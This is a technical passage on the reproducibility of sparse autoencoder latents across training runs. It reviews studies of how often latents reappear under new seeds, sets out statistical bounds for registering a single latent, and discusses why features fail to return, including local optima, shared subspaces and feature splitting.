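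If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in each new run, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would miss all eight, not 35%. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how often they return. If the first pair was typical, the 65% that matched at least once did so in about 65% of the runs on average (0.42 / 0.65), compared with 42% for all latents. It is hard for the registrant to find out which group a particular latent belongs to.

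In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggested that close to 60% of learned features might depend on the seed. But many latents with no match in one run have a match in another, so a single comparison overstates the share that never return. Even the 35% with no match in any of eight other runs includes some that return occasionally, because a latent with a 10% chance of reappearing in each run has a 43% chance of being absent from all eight. The share without any match fell slowly as they added dictionaries, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. This hints that some latents would never reappear, but nine dictionaries are few to extrapolate from.

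Gerasimov and colleagues estimated the probability that each latent returns under a new seed. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens of web text. They chose one SAE as the anchor and, for each of its latents, calculated the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match by their nearest-neighbour rule. The average over all the anchor's latents was about 0.75.

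The paper defines a latent as stable if this fraction is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By these definitions, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The distribution has a tall peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0, and the paper describes the middle as thinly populated. However, 38% of latents still fall between the cut-offs, and they must average about 0.6 or a little more for the overall average to be 0.75. A registrant could easily pick one of these latents, which will return more often than not but may well be absent from the one dictionary that a later tester trains.

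Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for the same layer and dictionary size are 45% stable and 8% unstable, so a gap of several points between two studies may mean very little. The much larger drop with an untrained GPT-2 is more informative, since it implies that latents return because of something the language model has learned.

### Which latents come back

Latents that fire often tend to return under a new seed more than rare ones do, but a high firing rate doesn't guarantee it. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the latents with the highest firing rates tended to have counterparts in all eight other runs, and those with the lowest rates tended to have none. But they saw many exceptions in between, including a good number of unmatched latents that fired more often than the typical fully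 matched one.

A latent's description reveals more about its stability. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the latents, then searched the descriptions for certain words. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "wr", and a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar negations. They also gave GPT-5 a hundred labelled descriptions, without explaining the labels, and asked it to sort a hundred new ones. It sorted 88 correctly, but the new descriptions all came from the two extremes of stability, so the task was easier than the one a registrant faces.

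Latent 5888, the legal-citation latent, is hard to classify by this standard because its description covers both abbreviations, which are a surface form, and their role in a citation.

A high description score is weaker evidence that a latent will return. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. Paulo and Belrose also found higher average scores for latents that appeared in more of their runs, but many high-scoring latents appeared in only one. Like latent 5888, the two other law-related latents in its dictionary are well described but have no good partner in seed 2. Their scores are even higher, at 0.865 and 0.91, and their assigned partners have similarities of only 0.10 and 0.27. All three examples are hand-picked, but they show that a researcher can write a sensible hypothesis about a well-described latent and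 find no good match for that latent in the next run.

Stable latents are also preferable if the hypothesis is about what the model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen groups of latents to zero and measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed the activations and how much worse GPT-2 then predicted the next token. Because unstable latents fire less often, they removed four for every stable one, which more than compensates for the difference (four times 0.18% is 0.72%). Removing the unstable latents still did little damage by either measure, while removing the smaller number of stable ones did a good deal more.

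The test balances the number of firings but not their strength, and stable latents are more likely to have very large activations, so removing one tends to take more out of the reconstruction. This doesn't undermine the result, because large activations are one way for a latent to matter. But the groups were random samples, and a group can have a small total effect even if one of its latents is important for a narrow task. A registrant whose unstable latent seems to control how the model completes citations would have to test that latent directly.

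### Sparsity, architecture and training length

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their measurement for several kinds of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer, with the dictionary size fixed at 16,384. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
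| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Raising k improves a TopK SAE's reconstruction but makes its latents less repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found this trend, and Lim and colleagues found a much steeper decline in repeatability. In their Pythia-70M dictionaries, 64% of latents matched in both partner runs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and 3.4% at k = 256. Most latents in the k = 256 dictionaries were dead, which explains part of the drop, but only about 16% of the live ones matched in both runs. That model's activations have just 512 dimensions, so a code with 256 active latents is barely sparse. With so many latents available for each token, different runs can presumably reconstruct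 the activations about equally well using different combinations.

ReLU SAEs are much more stable than TopK SAEs. At around 60 active latents, 81% of ReLU latents are stable against 52% for TopK, though the ReLU SAE reconstructs the activations less accurately. Two other rows suggest that worse reconstruction isn't the only reason for the higher stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 have almost the same explained variance, and 76% of latents are stable in the first against 62% in the second, though the ReLU SAE uses nearly three times as many active latents. JumpReLU gives a cleaner comparison with TopK. At an explained variance of 0.902, 60% of JumpReLU latents are stable with 93 active, and 50% of TopK latents are stable with 80 active.

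Paulo and Belrose also report more overlap for ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, and for Gated SAEs, another design trained with an L1 penalty. They suggest that TopK SAEs overlap less because TopK is discontinuous. A tiny change in the input can push a latent out of the top k and switch it off, which may create more places for training to get stuck.

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking in an experiment on artificial data. They generated the data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with up to three active at a time, and scored each SAE by the average cosine between its latents and the true features. TopK scored 0.97 and the standard SAE 0.63. But they had set k to the true number of active features and the dictionary size to the true number of features, and nobody knows either number for a language model. The result is good evidence that TopK can recover features when its settings are right,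 but the GPT-2 comparison is a better guide to what will happen to a latent in a real dictionary.

Longer training makes latents more likely to return, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then flattened at about 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly at the end. Lim and colleagues saw a large gain over a shorter range. Of the latents they could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. A lightly trained dictionary is therefore a bad place to look for a registered latent, but no amount of training tried so far makes every latent return.

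Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs trained on much less data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs (which apply the TopK limit to a batch of tokens as a whole) on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from 2% at 5 million to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 5 million.

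They also counted latents with a looser kind of counterpart, where the encoder and decoder matchings picked the same partner, however low the similarity. At 5 million activations, 67% of latents already had one. The average decoder cosine of the matched pairs was only 0.454, which weakens the suggestion that most features are recognisable early and only need sharpening, and the 67% figure has a more serious problem.

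In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). If the runs were independent, the chance of two or more such coincidences in three pairs would be about one in 90 million, even with 16,384 latents, the smaller of the two dictionary sizes they used. The runs therefore very probably started from the same weights, although they do not mention seeds in describing the training set-up.

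Pair 2782 has an average similarity below 0.2, and its two descriptions have little in common beyond mathematics. One is about the word "average" and the other is about mathematical formatting and code. Two latents could easily look like this if they started from the same weights and then learned different things, keeping just enough of the starting direction for both matchings to pair them. An unknown part of the 67% may therefore be left over from initialisation, so the figure can't be taken as the chance of finding a counterpart under a new seed.

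The strict figures have a similar weakness. If the runs shared their starting weights, the rise from 2% to 29% partly measures how much of the long run's training the short run had completed. It is also unclear how much of the rise is due to data alone, because the paper makes two statements that are hard to reconcile. It says that every budget used the same number of optimisation steps, but also that each selected activation was used once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations would last about 2,400 steps and 500 million about 244,000. The safest reading is that a dictionary trained on a few million activations can reconstruct well while most of its latents are still far from settled.

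### Why the published percentages differ

The three headline figures use different matching criteria. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of latents that match in one partner run, Lim and colleagues' 64% is the share that match in both of two, and Gerasimov and colleagues' 52% is the share that match in at least 91 of 95. If every latent in a dictionary had a reappearance probability of 0.8, the first method would give 80%, the second 64%, and the third almost zero. The GPT-2 figure comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the average reappearance probability, 0.75, so their result differs from Gerasimov and colleagues' by more than 42% and 52% suggest.

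The choice of model and dictionary size could explain some of the remaining gap, but probably not most of it. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, the same dictionary size and model that Paulo and Belrose used, except that their version of the model was trained on deduplicated text. At the three layers they tried, between 53% and 57% of latents were stable, meaning that their reappearance probability was at least 0.95. At the layer with 57%, the average reappearance probability must therefore be at least 0.54, which is well above 0.42.

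The matching rule is a likely cause, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, and the encoder condition removed most of the matches in Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries. But the two studies also used different training texts, budgets and activations. Paulo and Belrose trained on the output of one of the model's feedforward blocks, while Gerasimov and colleagues trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. Until someone applies both rules to the same runs, we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

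For Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30% of their latents. Both the model and the dictionary were much larger than in the Pythia experiment, so we can't attribute the drop from 42% to either one. When Paulo and Belrose varied only the number of latents on Pythia, larger dictionaries overlapped less. Gerasimov and colleagues found a less regular pattern. At layer 7 of GPT-2, the stable share barely changed between 16,384 and 65,536 latents (45% to 43%). Over the same range at layer 7 of Pythia 160M, it rose from 51% to 57% at the middle size and then fell to 32%.

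The layer can matter as much as the size. In GPT-2, 22% of 16,384 latents were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, the unstable share fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. In Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds was roughly constant through the middle layers and lower in the early and late layers.

Older studies that reported more than 90% agreement between GPT-2 dictionaries used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents, both of which increased agreement in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Song and colleagues cite 30% as the low end for standard SAEs, but that figure comes from TopK SAEs trained on Llama. Such details are easily lost when one paper cites another's percentage, so a registrant who borrows one should check the SAE type, layer, size and matching rule against the planned test.

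### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of extra dictionaries takes a lot of compute and may be infeasible for a large model. Lim and colleagues therefore asked whether a single run is enough to predict which of its latents will return. In their three Pythia-70M dictionaries, they labelled a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither.

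They then computed six statistics for each latent, using one dictionary and a sample of text:

- how often it fires
- how strongly it fires when it does
- how much the reconstruction error grows without it, on tokens where it fires
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias
- its neighbour crowding, which is the average cosine between its decoder vector and the ten nearest decoder vectors in the same dictionary

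A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, combined the six statistics into one score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, so random guessing would achieve 0.5. At k = 64, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.869, and firing frequency alone reached 0.610. Leaving frequency out of the combined score did not measurably lower its AUROC, and on GPT-2 small, frequency alone did no better than chance.

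Neighbour crowding was the best single predictor, at 0.816. Latents in crowded parts of the dictionary returned more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because it seems that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region seems to leave more freedom. They suggest that crowded regions may contain concepts to which the model devotes a lot of capacity, but have not tested this.

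The predictor also works on dictionaries other than the one used to fit it. When fitted to one seed, it did almost as well on another. When fitted to Pythia-70M and applied to Pythia-410M, it scored 0.819, compared with 0.831 for a predictor fitted to the larger model's own labels. On GPT-2 small, it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, but 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. A predictor fitted after 50 million tokens of training scored only 0.697 when applied after a billion.

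These are good results for a method that takes so little compute, but they don't give the registrant a reappearance probability. One reason is that the labels rest on only two partner runs. A latent with a true probability of 0.7 has a 49% chance of being labelled stable, a 9% chance of being labelled unstable, and a 42% chance of matching in exactly one run. Lim and colleagues excluded this last group from both fitting and scoring. In their Pythia-160M dictionaries, it included roughly one in six of the latents that fired often enough to measure. These latents are the hardest to classify, so the AUROC for all latents would probably be lower. However, the advantage over firing frequency grew slightly when the labels came from five seeds instead of three.

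A regression score of 0.8 also does not mean that 80% of such latents return, because Lim and colleagues gave the stable and unstable classes equal total weight even though stable latents are more common. The weighting is a sensible way to keep the predictor from labeling every latent stable. They have tried the method only on TopK SAEs, at one layer of each model, with the data in the same order in every run.

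Researchers can reasonably use the predictor to choose between candidates. A researcher with five interesting latents and the resources to study only one could compute the six statistics, drop the latents with poor scores, and train partner runs for the best remaining candidate.

### Estimating the probability for one latent

To estimate the reappearance probability p of a particular latent, the registrant trains N partner dictionaries with the planned recipe and new seeds, applies the matching rule to each, and counts the matches, X. The estimate is

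p̂ = X / N

If the runs are independent, X follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The estimate alone can mislead when N is small, because two matches out of two and 95 out of 95 both give p̂ = 1. The registration should therefore include a lower bound.

The usual one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of only 5%. If all N runs match, that probability is p^N. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

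p = 0.05^(1/N)

If some runs fail to match, the bound has no such simple formula, but any statistics package can compute the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. The table gives the bound when all runs match and when all but one match.

| Partner runs | Lower bound if all match | Lower bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
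| 59 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Lim and colleagues label a latent stable on the basis of two partners, but those two runs are consistent with a true probability p as low as 0.22. Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries provide eight partners for each latent, and matches in all eight give a lower bound of 0.69. A claim that p is at least 0.95 requires 59 matches in 59 runs, or 92 matches in 93 runs. Of the studies described here, only the one with 96 GPT-2 dictionaries could support such a claim about an individual latent.

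The same reasoning gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/N) for a latent that never matches. Latent 5888 has missed once, in seed 2, so its upper bound is 0.95, which rules out almost nothing. Eight misses would lower the bound to 0.31. Paulo and Belrose have published their trained dictionaries, so a registrant could check latent 5888 against the other seven seeds without training anything. The registrant would then have a much better idea of whether the latent is worth registering for a retrained-dictionary test.

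These bounds use only the latent's own record. Where researchers already know how reappearance probabilities are distributed in a dictionary, a short record can support a more optimistic estimate. A simplified version of the GPT-2 distribution has 52% of latents at 0.99, 10% at 0.01 and 38% at 0.62, which reproduces the overall average of 0.75. Under this distribution, a randomly chosen latent that has matched in two runs is likely to be one of the stable ones, and its chance of matching in a third is about 0.91, compared with the lower bound of 0.22 from its own record. But the higher estimate relies almost entirely on data from other latents, and it is valid only if the registrant's dictionary has a similar distribution. A registration could report both numbers and explain where the second comes from.

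Choosing latents or runs by their results can invalidate either calculation. Suppose a dictionary contains a thousand latents, each with a true probability of 0.6 of matching in a partner run. About ten of them will match in all nine partner runs by luck (0.6⁹ is about 0.01). A researcher who searches the whole dictionary for perfect records may pick one of these and report a lower bound of 0.72, which is above the true value. To avoid this, the registrant can choose the latent for its content before looking at any partner run, or use one set of runs to choose it and a fresh set to estimate p. The registrant also has to fix N in advance, because the count is no longer binomial if they keep adding runs until the record looks good, or drop a run after seeing that the latent is missing.

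The partner runs also have to resemble the runs that the later tester will make, including using a new data order for each run. An estimate is weak evidence about the later test if it comes from dictionaries trained on a billion tokens and the test uses one trained on 50 million, or if it compares only decoders and the test also compares encoders. Recording the best cosine from each run, as well as whether the run passed, is useful because nine matches at around 0.95 and nine at around 0.72 give the same p̂ and the same bound, but the latent with the lower cosines could fail in most runs after a slight change to the recipe.

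## Finding out why a feature fails to return

When a retrained dictionary has no match for latent 5888, there are four likely explanations. One of the runs may have been too short. Both runs may have been long enough but ended in different local optima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. The language model may represent something real that many sets of latents describe equally well, so each run learns a different set. Or the latent may be an artefact of its first run and correspond to nothing in the model. The registrant has to find out which explanation applies, because extra training only helps with the first.

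### When two runs have to agree

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to separate these causes. Scale the decoder vectors of two SAEs to length 1, then reorder one dictionary to bring it as close as possible to the other. The distance between the decoder matrices D and D′ is

d(D, D′) = min_P ‖D − D′P‖

where P runs over all reorderings and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They define the same distance for the encoders. Both distances shrink to zero as the number of training activations grows, if four conditions hold:

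- **Common objective.** Both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism and loss, and give the same weight to each kind of activation.
- **Statistical consistency.** With enough data, the average loss on the training sample approaches the average loss on the whole population of activations, for every setting of the weights.
- **Optimisation consistency.** Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
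- **Identifiability.** All solutions with the lowest population loss contain the same encoder and decoder vectors, apart from their order, and every other dictionary is worse by some margin.

The proof is that both runs approach the best solutions, which are all the same dictionary, so the runs approach each other. Ghosh and colleagues state the theorem for one SAE trained on a full sample and another trained on a random fraction of it, but the same reasoning applies to two SAEs trained with different seeds.

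A registrant can archive the training recipe so that every run has a common objective, but a laboratory that retrains on different text no longer shares that objective. Selecting activations can also change it. When Ghosh and colleagues chose 5 million activations from Gemma 2 2B to be as spread out as possible, instead of at random, the average length of the selected vectors was 29% higher. Random sampling ensures statistical consistency, at least in the limit. Nobody can guarantee the other two conditions for a real SAE. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so a registrant can't use it to judge whether a billion tokens is close to the limit.

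### Short runs and local optima

Too little training is the easiest cause to test for. The registrant repeats the partner runs with several times as many tokens and checks whether the registered latent's best cosine rises. If it goes from 0.5 to 0.65 to 0.75, the earlier runs were too short. If it stays at 0.44, more tokens probably won't help. In the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, the share of unstable latents stopped falling at about 8%.

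Local optima are harder to detect. The SAE loss is nonconvex and has many of them, and gradient descent ends up in one. A huge number differ only in the order of their latents, which is harmless because the dictionary is the same, but others may contain different dictionaries. In a TopK SAE, a latent outside the top k on some token gets no gradient from the reconstruction error there, so a latent that happens to enter the top k on a group of tokens early in training may stay there.

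The best evidence for this cause comes from *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, which tests an SAE with a more powerful encoder that refines its latent activations over several steps. On artificial data built from 4,096 random directions, two runs of this SAE learned almost identical dictionaries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999. On Pythia-160M activations, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the paper's four designs (0.148, against 0.166 for a standard TopK SAE). However, its dictionaries were slightly less similar between runs than those of the standard SAE (0.797 against 0.813). The paper concludes that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, since the encoder is clearly expressive enough.

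That conclusion is plausible, but the results don't prove it. The artificial data were built from a true dictionary, but nobody knows whether Pythia's activations have one. If they don't, a better encoder could lower the error and still learn a different dictionary in each training run.

Comparing the final losses helps a little. If the run without the latent has a clearly higher loss, it probably got stuck in a worse solution. If the losses are equal, the registrant could transplant the old latent by copying its encoder vector, bias and decoder vector over a dead latent in the new dictionary, then continue training both this dictionary and an unmodified control for the same number of steps. If the transplanted latent stays in place and the loss falls below the control's, the new dictionary was missing something useful. If it stays and the loss doesn't change, the two solutions are about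 equally good, which suggests that there is no unique basis. If it drifts away or dies, it isn't useful in the new dictionary, either because other latents already do the same job or because it was never useful.

### What makes a dictionary unique

Identifiability has two parts, because an SAE learns both a dictionary and a rule for which latents fire. For a fixed dictionary, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition in terms of the spark, which is the smallest number of decoder vectors that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation vector has two different representations with at most m active latents each. The difference between two such representations would be a combination of at most 2m decoder vectors that adds up to zero, which a spark above 2m rules out. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so nobody can check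 the condition directly on a dictionary of thousands of latents.

When the condition fails, two SAEs can share a dictionary but activate different latents on the same input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that such dictionaries exist. In its standard TopK runs on Pythia-160M, the paired decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.813, but the intersection over union of the active latents was only 0.398. Poorly matched latents account for some of that gap, but even a good decoder match does not guarantee that a claim about firing will hold in another run.

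A stronger result, about the dictionary itself, comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the activation vector f(x) for every input x is exactly

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where the aᵢ are fixed directions, the zᵢ are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any input. The directions must also be well separated. For some fixed γ > 0, any combination of up to 2K of them has a length of at least γ times the length of its list of coefficients, so no 2K of them can be linearly dependent. Finally, the combinations must be rich. For every set of K features, there have to be inputs that activate exactly those features, in proportions varied enough that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains them all.

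Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that reproduces f exactly with the same number of latents and the same K is the same dictionary with its latents reordered. No exact dictionary has a smaller K, and one with fewer latents must activate at least 2K of them on some inputs. If language models satisfy the assumptions, there is a correct dictionary for SAEs to find, and a missing latent is caused by the training run or its settings.

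Real SAEs fall short of the assumptions in several ways. One is that they reconstruct their inputs only approximately. The main GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. Even if only one exact dictionary exists, different runs may find different approximate ones. Peng and colleagues' second theorem covers approximate and undersized dictionaries, but it guarantees recovery only for the most prevalent features, so it may not cover a rare one.

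The richness condition is also very demanding. With 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ possible sets, so no corpus can contain them all. Missing a few sets may not matter, but if two features always occur together, nothing in the data can separate them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a different identifiability theorem with similar requirements. Features must rarely co-occur and must be well separated, or recovering them becomes much harder or even impossible.

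A milder gap arises when one feature implies another. Suppose a citation feature c is active only when a broader legal-text feature p is active. For any λ ≥ 0,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

The right-hand side is an equally sparse description with a different direction for citations. If a_p and a_c are perpendicular, the cosine between the old and new citation directions is 1/√(1 + λ²), which is 0.71 for λ = 1 and 0.45 for λ = 2. A decoder rule with a threshold of 0.7 would reject the match at λ = 2. But as Peng and colleagues point out, each feature is still active on exactly the same inputs as before. The activations of the two citation latents are also perfectly correlated, since one is a constant multiple of the other. For a claim about when a latent fires, the citation latent has therefore returned.

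### The same subspace with a different basis

The separation condition fails badly when many features share a small subspace. Take two perpendicular decoder vectors in a plane, e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and turn both by 60 degrees. The new pair is b₁ = (0.5, 0.87) and b₂ = (−0.87, 0.5). The cosines of e₁ with the new vectors are 0.5 and −0.87, so its best signed match is 0.5 and it fails the usual threshold. Yet the plane has not changed. Every vector in it, including e₁, is still a combination of b₁ and b₂:

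e₁ = 0.5 b₁ − 0.87 b₂

An SAE's latent activations can't be negative, so two latents can only reconstruct vectors in the wedge between their directions, and rotating the pair moves the wedge. Covering a whole plane takes at least three latents, for example at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If a new SAE learns these three directions rotated by 60 degrees, its latents still cover the plane, but each old latent's best match has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. A tester would report that all three latents had disappeared, although the new SAE can reconstruct everything the old one could.

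Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. They measured the effective rank of the latents' decoder vectors, which is roughly the number of dimensions the vectors spread over (the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1). They compared equal-sized groups of unstable and stable latents, because a larger group could fill more dimensions. The effective rank was 0.59 to 0.65 of the model's width for unstable latents and 0.80 to 0.81 for stable ones.

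Unstable latents also occupy a similar region from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of the unstable latents in one dictionary captured the unstable latents of other dictionaries nearly as well as those dictionaries' own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one run worked almost as well on another. This is good evidence that unstable latents are more than random noise, but they still spread over about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random vector has, on average, 59% of its squared length inside a 450-dimensional subspace, so finding an old latent mostly inside one would mean very little. These results describe unstable latents as a population and don't provide a subspace to preregister for any single latent.

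To check that a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane, a rank-2 block. Each activation was the sum of eight features. In TopK SAEs trained from several seeds, the 80 general features returned almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. The SAEs still agreed on the plane better than chance.

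The rotation of latents within the plane can't fully explain that 0.25. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows 45.6 degrees on either side, so a latent at a random angle in a plane would match at least one of 20 others with a probability above 99%. The SAEs probably put only a few latents in the plane, or tilted them out of it by mixing in other features. Gerasimov and colleagues also partly recovered the 20 features by clustering activations on which a single unstable latent fired, after correcting for the reconstruction error, though they had to know how many features to look for. A latent that keeps changing can therefore reflect specific features that the SAE has failed to separate.

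Gerasimov and colleagues caution that these results show one possible mechanism and do not prove that it produces every unstable latent in a real model.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

A subspace can also lack a natural basis because the concept is continuous. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined concepts such as years, colours, temperatures and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each concept lay along a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold. The days of the week, for example, formed a loop. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from one day towards the next, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the model seems to use the shape.

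An SAE can represent such a shape in two main ways. One is what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, where a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace around the manifold and fires together on every point of it. The other is tiling, where each latent fires on one stretch of the manifold and the group covers all of it. The SAEs they trained on Llama fell in between, with many partly redundant latents firing on overlapping stretches, which they call dilution. On the years manifold, some latents responded to the decade and others to the last digit, so the latter fired again every ten years.

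Tiling can explain why a latent fails to return. Imagine that a model places the months on a circle and an SAE covers it with three latents, centred on January, May and September. Another run could centre them on March, July and November. This is the same 60-degree turn as before, so every best match is 0.5. A claim about "the January latent" would fail in the second run, although both dictionaries represent the calendar equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains the instability others had found. The explanation fits, but it is unknown how much of the instability it accounts for. It seems to explain dates and colours better than unstable latents for words that begin with "wr".

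They also tested ways to find latents that belong to the same manifold. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors failed to group them, as did the correlation between their activations. Two latents that cover different parts of a loop may point in unrelated directions and never fire on the same token. Measures based on which latents fire together, or do so unusually rarely, worked much better. The comparison used only three concepts with three latents each, so it only suggests a method to try. It also suggests that a registrant who collects an old latent's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity could miss much of its group.

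Peng and colleagues dispute the need for manifolds. They show that features with unrelated directions can produce a curved shape just because their activations are correlated, and they recover the shapes for dates and colours from small sets of latents. If this holds generally, dates do have a unique set of underlying features, and a large enough dictionary should converge on it. But their evidence comes from two embedding models, while most SAE claims are about the inner layers of models that generate text.

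### The puzzle of crowded latents

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours returned more often than isolated latents, which is the opposite of what we would expect if shared subspaces caused instability.

Latents in crowded regions may return more often because those regions hold important concepts, while isolated latents are more often accidents of initialisation. The matching rule could also produce this pattern, because in a crowded region a new dictionary will always have some direction close enough to pass, whether or not it is the same feature. This can happen even in two dimensions. Three evenly spaced latents can all lose their matches when rotated together, but four at right angles never can, because one of the new vectors is always within 45 degrees of each old one, a cosine of at least about 0.71.

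Lim and colleagues argue against this explanation, citing activation correlations that identified the matched latent, not the next-best candidate, even in crowded regions. This is convincing for the latents they checked, which were all stable.

The finding also conflicts with the subspace account less than it appears to, because crowding depends on a latent's ten nearest neighbours, while effective rank describes hundreds of latents together. Vectors confined to 450 dimensions can still be far apart. A registrant should therefore not take close neighbours as a sign that a latent lacks a unique basis.

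### What each diagnosis means for a registration

If the latent's best cosine is still rising with the number of training tokens, the registrant should train longer before registering and specify the larger token count in the recipe for the later test. If the latent appears in only some longer runs of the same kind, local optima are the likely cause, and the claim has to allow for several runs or be limited to the frozen dictionary.

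If the latent's direction changes but a small group of latents in each new dictionary spans the original direction, the registrant should register the subspace instead of the latent. This is only meaningful if the group is small. A random direction in 768 dimensions has less than 1% of its squared length inside the span of five given latents, but choosing the best five out of 32,768 raises that figure, so the comparison needs a baseline whose latents are chosen the same way. If the latent's direction changes but its firing pattern returns, as in the legal-text example, the registrant can keep a claim about firing by matching latents on their activations.

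The registrant should drop the claim about the model if the latent is still missing after long training, no small group of latents replaces it, and removing it from the original dictionary has no measurable effect. Low stability alone is not enough reason to drop the claim. Gerasimov and colleagues assembled a dictionary from latents that recurred across runs, and when they trained it a little further, some of those latents moved to less repeatable directions, which suggests that such directions can help reconstruction.

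A shared subspace is a reasonable guess for latent 5888, because its dictionary contains other legal-text latents. The registrant could test this guess on the other published dictionaries, but would have to do so before the confirmatory run. Someone who picks the diagnosis afterwards can explain away almost any missing latent by finding a group of new latents that roughly spans it.

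## Checking what a change of dictionary size does to a feature

Retraining a dictionary with a new seed changes it at random, but changing the number of latents also changes it systematically. In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents may replace latent 5888. The latent may also remain with almost the same decoder vector but stop firing on some citations, which is harder to notice.

### From one broad latent to several narrow ones

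Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic first described feature splitting in 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One of their dictionaries had a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents divided up the same text, with one firing on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 that encoded plain ASCII text. Bricken and colleagues also conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain a model's true features.

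Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 and moved latents from one SAE to another, which they call stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from individual latents, so researchers can add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one without retraining either. If the reconstruction error falls, the added latent is "novel", because it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the added latent is a "reconstruction" latent, because the smaller dictionary already had the information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. A reconstruction latent can replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

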